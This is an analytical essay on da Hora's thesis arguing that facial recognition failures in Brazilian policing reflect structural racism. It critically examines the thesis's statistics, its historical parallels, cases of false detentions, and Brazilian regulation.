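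The thesis lists lighting, pose, expression, age and hair among the technical factors that affect performance. Da Hora doesn't return to them when explaining the racial gap, which makes technical and structural causes look more separate than they are. For example, a camera's poor exposure of dark faces is a technical fault, and the manufacturer's decision to test it mainly on pale faces could be part of a racist pattern.

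### Galton's composite portraits

Da Hora also links photography to facial recognition through Francis Galton, the British statistician who coined the word "eugenics". Galton overlaid photographs of convicted men to make a single blended portrait, hoping to find the typical face of a criminal. The attempt failed, and da Hora says this is because criminality can't be found in anyone's genes or face.

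The thesis then discusses a 2016 paper in which Chinese researchers claimed to tell criminals from non-criminals by features such as the curve of the lips and the distance between the inner corners of the eyes. The paper included average faces that resembled Galton's portraits. The researchers were attempting much the same thing as Galton with newer tools.

The comparison with Galton is looser for police face searches. Galton blended many men into one type, whereas a face matcher learns to tell people apart and makes no guess about anyone's character. In *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, da Hora acknowledges this difference and argues that the harm occurs earlier, when a system converts a face into numbers. On this view, Galton's portraits and modern embeddings both reduce a person to a standard form that is then taken as the truth about them. The paper adds that Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald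 Fisher developed statistical methods still in use, such as correlation, while promoting eugenics.

The connection to Galton is a historical parallel. His motives do not make a correlation less accurate for Black people than for white people, and the history can't explain why one algorithm has a racial gap and another does not. It may matter when deciding whether institutions should sort people by their faces at all.

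### Who writes the rules

Da Hora bases the argument about developers on a survey called QuemCodaBR ("who codes, Brazil"). It found that women and Black people made up only a third of technology professionals in Brazil, and that 32.7% of technology teams had no Black member. Da Hora then asks who is creating the rules of the codes ("Quem está criando as regras dos códigos?"). Da Hora also writes in the thesis that most authors, teachers and students in computer science courses are white.

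The survey figure is high. If half of all workers were Black and companies formed teams of five at random, only about 3% of teams would have no Black member. But the survey covers technology teams in general, and only in Brazil, so it can't describe the American and Chinese companies whose products *Gender Shades* tested.

A homogeneous team could plausibly build worse software in several ways. Its members may collect the faces easiest for them to find, which could be those of people like themselves. They may test the product on a standard test set without checking who is in it, and a single accuracy figure would then hide a failure on a small group. They may also not encounter the failure when they use the product themselves. Joy Buolamwini noticed the problem in face-tracking software because it couldn't detect her own face until she wore a white mask.

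None of this shows that adding Black developers would lower error rates, or by how much. The nearest evidence is NIST's finding that some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. The Chinese teams may have noticed errors that others overlooked, but it is at least as likely that they had more East Asian faces to train on. NIST also compared countries of development, not teams of known racial make-up. A proper test would give different teams the same data and computing power and compare their algorithms' error rates. Even that might miss part of the effect, since one of the main things a more diverse team could change is the data.

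An all-white team can also measure errors by race if someone requires it to. IBM announced a version of its software with different training data after outsiders published the error rates. This suggests independent testing can achieve some of what da Hora wants from a more representative profession, though Buolamwini's own experience shows that somebody first has to think of the test.

### Da Hora's later research

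At Unicamp, da Hora took up a more technical question than any in the thesis. The university lists a master's project on how differences in facial geometry affect recognition algorithms across ethnic groups. Sandra Avila, a computer scientist, and Marisol Marini supervised it, with scholarships from DeepMind and Brazil's research council, CNPq. The listing includes no results. The question is worth studying because, as Krishnapriya and colleagues had pointed out, comparisons between Black and white people mix up skin tone with face shape. A study that separated the two could show how much of the gap comes from shape.

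In *Recognition under suspicion* (2025), da Hora and her supervisors, Marini and Avila, combine anthropology with computer science to examine how developers of facial recognition produce knowledge. They object to treating ethics as a matter of a technology's direct, visible effects, and they argue that developers knowingly limit the role of ethics in their work. Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how much any cause contributes to error rates.

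Da Hora's profile in A+ Alliance's *Global Directory* mentions two other publications for practitioners and the public: a book in Portuguese that explains algorithms to a broad audience, and a co-written chapter called "Mitigating Bias in Machine Learning". The chapter examines the roots of injustice in machine learning and proposes ways to reduce bias. It probably belongs to McGraw Hill's collection of the same title, whose opening chapter covers definitions of fairness, ways of measuring it and tools for detecting bias. In *Teaching Justice*, a review of the collection, Iyioku writes that its contributors treat algorithmic bias as more than a technical issue while still giving clear technical instructions for reducing it.

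That combination is close to the thesis's "not only" wording, but it is harder to reconcile with da Hora's 2026 position that the harm can't be reduced to "a demographic bias that better training data could correct".

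## Why da Hora calls the failures structural racism

Da Hora traces that harm to a history much older than computers. If that history explains how police use facial recognition today, they would still be using it within an unequal system even if the software were more accurate.

### From slavery to police cameras

Da Hora's thesis relies on *Dark Matters* (2015) by Simone Browne, who teaches African diaspora studies at the University of Texas at Austin. Browne argues that surveillance was essential to transatlantic slavery. Slaveholders kept millions of people against their will and tracked them as property, which created a constant demand for ways to monitor Black people. Traders branded their captives, and in the United States skin colour itself became evidence of legal status. In da Hora's account, people who escaped by passing as white had therefore escaped the biometric profile of their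 time.

Da Hora then argues that biometric technologies such as facial recognition "are only continuing this logic". Police still watch Black neighbourhoods closely and stop young Black men far more often than other people, and the software lets them do this faster. Da Hora never explicitly says in the thesis that a more accurate system would do the same job more efficiently, but comes closest when quoting Safiya Noble, who writes that algorithmic oppression is fundamental to how the web operates and not just a glitch.

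No programmer or officer has to intend these failures. Da Hora cites the Brazilian jurist Silvio Almeida, who describes racism as part of the ordinary social order. *Neutralidade tecnológica* (Rosa, Pessoa and Lima, 2020) also uses his account.

Browne's history is weak support for the argument about Brazil. Most of da Hora's examples come from the United States, and the thesis doesn't trace how Brazilian police developed their own methods of surveillance. Brazil had more than three hundred years of slavery, so someone could probably write that history, but a resemblance between two practices doesn't prove that one came from the other. Present-day figures are better evidence of unequal policing. According to the news site Brasil de Fato (2020), police in the state of Rio de Janeiro killed 1,814 people in 2019, and 86% of them were Black, while 51% of people in the state identify as Black.

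Da Hora's later statements focus more on current politics. In *Tecnologias de controle e a produção da humanidade*, Bellini and Carniel summarise a 2023 work in which da Hora and Luca Belli call the unchecked spread of facial recognition a political failure as well as a technical one. In the 2025 interview in *Surveillance Algorithms*, da Hora says that weak regulation, historical racial inequality and police secrecy all increase the risks. Da Hora also says that authorities have used the technology to monitor protests, supporters' groups and Carnival parades, which discourages people from protesting. This harm doesn't depend on errors, since a camera that reliably identifies protesters may frighten them more than one that often misidentifies them.

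### The 90.5% figure

The thesis's main statistic on Brazil is that 90.5% of people arrested there through facial recognition are Black. It comes from the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a network of research groups that monitors violence and policing. Pablo Nunes, one of its coordinators, told Brasil de Fato that the network collected cases from the news and from police forces' own channels because no other data existed. It found 151 arrests in 2019, with 51.7% in Bahia, 37.1% in Rio de Janeiro, and the rest in Santa Catarina and Paraíba.

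The percentage doesn't cover all 151 people. Brasil de Fato (2019) explains that it includes only cases with a record of the person's race or a picture of them. The Rio Times' *Under growing criticism, facial recognition reaches 20 states in Brazil* puts the number of such cases at 42, which fits, since

$$\frac{38}{42} \approx 90.5\%$$

The race of the other 109 people is unknown, so the Black share among all 151 could be anywhere from 25% to 97%, though it is probably nearer the top of that range. CESeC, a research centre in Rio that belongs to the network, later counted 184 arrests for 2019 and again put the Black share above 90%, according to Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil*. But that count may also lack race data for some of the people arrested, and police may publish photographs of some kinds of arrest more than others.

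The Black share of those arrested should also be compared with the Black share of the population where the arrests took place. Most were in Bahia, where that population share is much larger than Rio's 51%. If it is about 80%, weighting the two states by their arrests gives a baseline of about 68%. At that rate, 28 or 29 of the 42 people would be Black, but the survey counted 38. Black people made up 69.1% of Brazil's prisoners in 2023 (Brasil de Fato, 2024). They therefore seem to have been overrepresented in these arrests, even compared with Brazil's prisons, although 42 cases from news and police reports are a small and possibly skewed sample.

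An arrest after a correct match with a valid warrant also counts towards the 90.5%, so the figure does not measure the software's errors, although The Rio Times describes all 151 people as arrested "without reason". The figure supports da Hora's claim about policing better than the claim about error rates. Nunes interprets it similarly, saying that facial recognition speeds up a system that has long punished Black people more than white people. Drug trafficking and robbery each accounted for 24% of the cases, and Nunes says the traffickers were nearly all small-time dealers.

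There is less evidence on mistakes. *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (Rodrigues, 2025) reports that CESeC identified 24 failures between 2019 and April 2025. It also quotes a report by CESeC and the federal public defender's office, which found that more than half of police stops prompted by the technology involved the wrong person. That failure rate is serious, but it doesn't show whether the errors affect Black people more than white people.

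### The 83% figure and photo identification

Da Hora writes in the thesis that 83% of people wrongly imprisoned in Brazil were jailed because of photo identification. But according to the title of the source in da Hora's footnote, 83% of people wrongly jailed through photo identification were Black. The correct figure is therefore about whom this type of mistake affects, not what causes wrongful imprisonment.

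In photo identification, police show pictures to a victim or witness, who picks out a suspect. This needs no algorithm, so the 83% figure can't be evidence of algorithmic error. Others also conflate the two practices. In a discussion of facial recognition, Bellini and Carniel include 73 mistaken identifications from 2012 to 2020, 58 of which were of Black men and other men of colour. But Brazil's first arrest from a facial recognition camera was at Salvador's Carnival in March 2019, so many of those cases probably involved photographs and witnesses.

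The corrected figure still supports da Hora's structural argument because it suggests that identification errors followed a racial pattern before police had the software. Da Hora also cites an analysis by the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo*, in which 60% of innocent people in prison were Black, as were 71% of those imprisoned because someone misidentified them. An officer who checks a facial recognition alert may make the same kind of mistake as a witness.

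### Camera placement, error rates and watch lists

A high share of false alerts on Black people can have several causes. In an invented example, 100,000 people, none of them wanted, walk past police cameras. Of these, 80,000 are Black and 20,000 are white. If the system wrongly flags 0.1% of each group, it produces 100 false alerts, 80 of them on Black people. If it wrongly flags 0.3% of Black people and 0.1% of white people, it produces 260 false alerts, 240 of them on Black people.

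Repeating the sum for a place where only half the passers-by are Black separates the effect of the cameras' location from the effect of unequal errors:

| Black share of passers-by | 0.1% error rate for everyone | 0.3% for Black people, 0.1% for white people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 of 100 false alerts (50%) | 150 of 200 false alerts (75%) |
| 80% | 80 of 100 false alerts (80%) | 240 of 260 false alerts (92%) |

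Moving the cameras raises the share of false alerts that involve Black people from 50% to 80% without any change to the software. Someone who tested only the algorithm would miss this, while someone who only counted false alerts couldn't tell how much of the disparity came from the algorithm or the location.

Police didn't always put the first cameras in poor Black neighbourhoods. Nunes said in 2019 that Rio's were in Copacabana and around the Maracanã stadium, and that some of Salvador's were in metro stations and bus terminals. These places were busy and not necessarily on the outskirts. The placement argument fits a later project in Rio better. In a 2022 document that Brasil de Fato describes, police proposed starting a wider expansion in Jacarezinho, a favela where a police raid had killed 28 people the year before. They used the violence there to justify the cameras.

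The racial makeup of the watch list adds a third effect. Suppose again that false matches occur only within each group and are equally likely in both. If a list that is half Black produces a false positive rate of 0.1% for everyone, a list of the same length that is 70% Black produces 0.14% for Black passers-by and 0.06% for white ones. Among the same 100,000 people, 112 Black people and 12 white people would then trigger false alerts, so 90% of the false alerts would be on Black people. If the software were also three times as likely to confuse two Black strangers as two white ones, Black people would receive 336 of 348 false alerts, or 97%.

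The 70% is an assumption, chosen because it is close to the Black share of Brazil's prison population. Thallita Lima of O Panóptico also says in *Surveillance Algorithms* that a database with many people of colour will lead the system to recognise more of them.

The list also affects correct matches. If 70% of wanted people are Black, software that found all of them without error would still lead to arrests that were 70% Black. Whether this is unjust depends on how people got onto the list. Rosa and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which police record more crime where they patrol most and use those records to justify more patrols there. To the extent that warrants result from this loop, arrests made with perfectly accurate cameras still reflect earlier police decisions about whom to search.

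### Gildeane Taislane Santos and other false alerts

In November 2023, police in Aracaju detained Gildeane Taislane Santos after a false match. She was finishing a cocktail at a beachfront venue when officers arrived with sirens on. She says they took her phone, smashed her glass on the floor and put her in the police car. She tried to tell them they had made a mistake, but they didn't believe her until they saw her identification.

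The software wrongly matched her with someone else, and the officers then treated the match as settled. A better algorithm wouldn't change how they behaved when it was wrong. Da Hora's structural argument is mostly about the officers' mistake. This case alone can't show that police would have treated a white woman better, because that would require comparable cases of white people whom the software wrongly flagged.

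Police in the same city made a similar mistake five months later. They took João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old Black personal trainer, out of the stands during the state football final and searched him roughly. They told him only after checking his documents that the system had confused him with a fugitive. Bastos complained on social media, and the state government suspended the military police's use of the technology, as Rodrigues reports.

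*De Olho nos Vigilantes*, a report by INCLO, an international network of civil liberties organisations, describes a 2025 case in which software in São Paulo matched an 80-year-old Black man with a white man accused of rape. Police released the 80-year-old after ten hours. An officer who compared the two faces should have noticed the mismatch.

Police detained a woman in Copacabana as a murder suspect in 2019, although they had arrested the real suspect in 2015, according to Bellini and Carniel. The watch list was four years out of date, so any alert for that suspect was bound to be wrong.

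### Objections to the structural argument

Facial recognition is getting more accurate, and new software bought for British police had no racial gap under good conditions. In the invented example, cutting the error rate on Black faces from 0.3% to 0.1% would spare 160 Black people a false alert. That is a large gain, and anyone arguing about social structure should acknowledge it. But 80% of the remaining false alerts would involve Black people, and correct matches would still depend on who is on the watch list.

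Lobato and Lima (2025), in *'Failure' as a space of critique and imagination*, have a different concern about the promise of improvement. They argue that Brazilian authorities introduce facial recognition as an experiment and then treat every failure as a lesson for the next version, so no failure is a reason to stop. A police force could partly address this by setting a limit on false alerts before a trial and ending the trial if the system exceeds it.

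Police forces defend the systems by citing the number of fugitives they catch. *Reconhecimento Facial* (2026), a study to which officers in Rio contributed, examines how effective the technology is at catching them. Some of these arrests may protect Black people, who are the main victims of homicide in Brazil, so a system that reduced murders could benefit the people da Hora worries about.

The available figures don't show that facial recognition improves public safety. At a street festival in Feira de Santana, Bahia, in 2019, cameras captured 1.3 million faces and produced 903 alerts, which led to only 15 arrests. Some of the other alerts may have been correct, if officers couldn't reach the person in time. *Surveillance Algorithms* cites a study in which more than half of Bahia's arrests were for minor crimes. Lima says that crime rates in Salvador haven't improved and that police killings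 have increased. That doesn't show the cameras caused the increase, but it makes a count of captured fugitives poor evidence of public safety.

A harder problem for da Hora is that the claim that the failures are structural racism, like Silva's definition of algorithmic racism, may be impossible to refute, because even a system with equal error rates could be consistent with it. Almeida's account contributes to this difficulty because it treats racism as more than a defect that isolated measures could fix.

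Researchers could test the claim by dividing it into things they can count. Among people whom the software wrongly flagged, they could compare how often police searched Black and white people and how long police held them. They could compare the number of cameras in neighbourhoods with similar crime but different racial make-up. They could also check whether Black suspects are more likely than white suspects to be put on the watch list for similar conduct. Equal results would count against da Hora's claim. The main obstacle at the moment is secrecy. Nunes says that state governments didn't respond when researchers asked for contracts, rules and information about databases.

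### Redesign, audits and a ban

Da Hora's remedies in the thesis begin with changing who holds power over the technology. Da Hora argues that a decolonial approach, which rejects ways of thinking inherited from colonialism, requires non-white people to lead the redesign of digital systems. Da Hora also links algorithmic audits and regulation to historical reparation and calls for computer scientists to study ethics, justice and racism.

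These remedies address different parts of the problem. An audit could find an unequal error rate or an outdated watch list. New leadership might change which products a team agrees to build, but it wouldn't by itself change where police put cameras or whom judges issue warrants against. Regulation could change both, if legislators were willing to restrict the police.

Digital rights activists launched the campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Get My Face Out of Your Sights") in May 2022 to seek a ban on facial recognition in public security, arguing that the technology violates privacy, freedom of assembly and equality. In 2024, the campaign worked with the digital rights group Access Now on a guide for people whom police detain after a false match. The guide advises them to ask why they are being arrested, identify themselves and ask bystanders to record what happens. In the thesis, da Hora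 describes an earlier form of such guidance, leaflets that abolitionists handed out to warn Black people about slave catchers.

The Instituto da Hora has also backed a ban. In 2025, it worked with Conectas, a Brazilian human rights organisation, to translate and publish the Portuguese edition of INCLO's report. Experts from INCLO's member organisations developed the report's principles. Da Hora was one of nine reviewers of the Portuguese edition and did not help write the original.

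INCLO calls for a ban on police use of facial recognition but also lists 18 principles for limiting the damage where police use it anyway. The principles would prohibit live facial recognition, require a judge's permission for other searches and make police disclose every misidentification. Police also could not question, arrest or detain anyone on the basis of a match alone. Either that rule or the ban on live recognition would have protected Santos, even if the software had made the same mistake.

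### Brazilian law

Brazil still had no national law specifically governing police facial recognition in late 2025. Its general data protection law, the LGPD, treats biometric data as sensitive, but Article 4 excludes data processing for public security and criminal investigation and leaves it to a separate law, which Congress had not passed. The national data protection authority therefore had no direct power over police projects, and each state or city could introduce a system under its own rules.

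The federal government had meanwhile helped to pay for the technology. Rosa and colleagues explain that Ordinance 793 of 2019 allowed states to use money from the National Public Security Fund for video surveillance with facial recognition. By April 2025 there were at least 376 active projects, which could monitor nearly 83 million people, or about 40% of the population.

The Senate approved a broad bill on artificial intelligence, PL 2338/2023, in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. It would ban real-time biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for criminal investigations, crimes in progress, missing people and the recapture of fugitives. CESeC and the public defender's office argue that these exceptions amount to a broad authorisation. The exception for fugitives covers the main way Brazilian police already use the cameras, including the search that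 led officers to Santos. Two narrower bills were also pending in late 2025, one setting transparency and audit rules and the other imposing a temporary moratorium.
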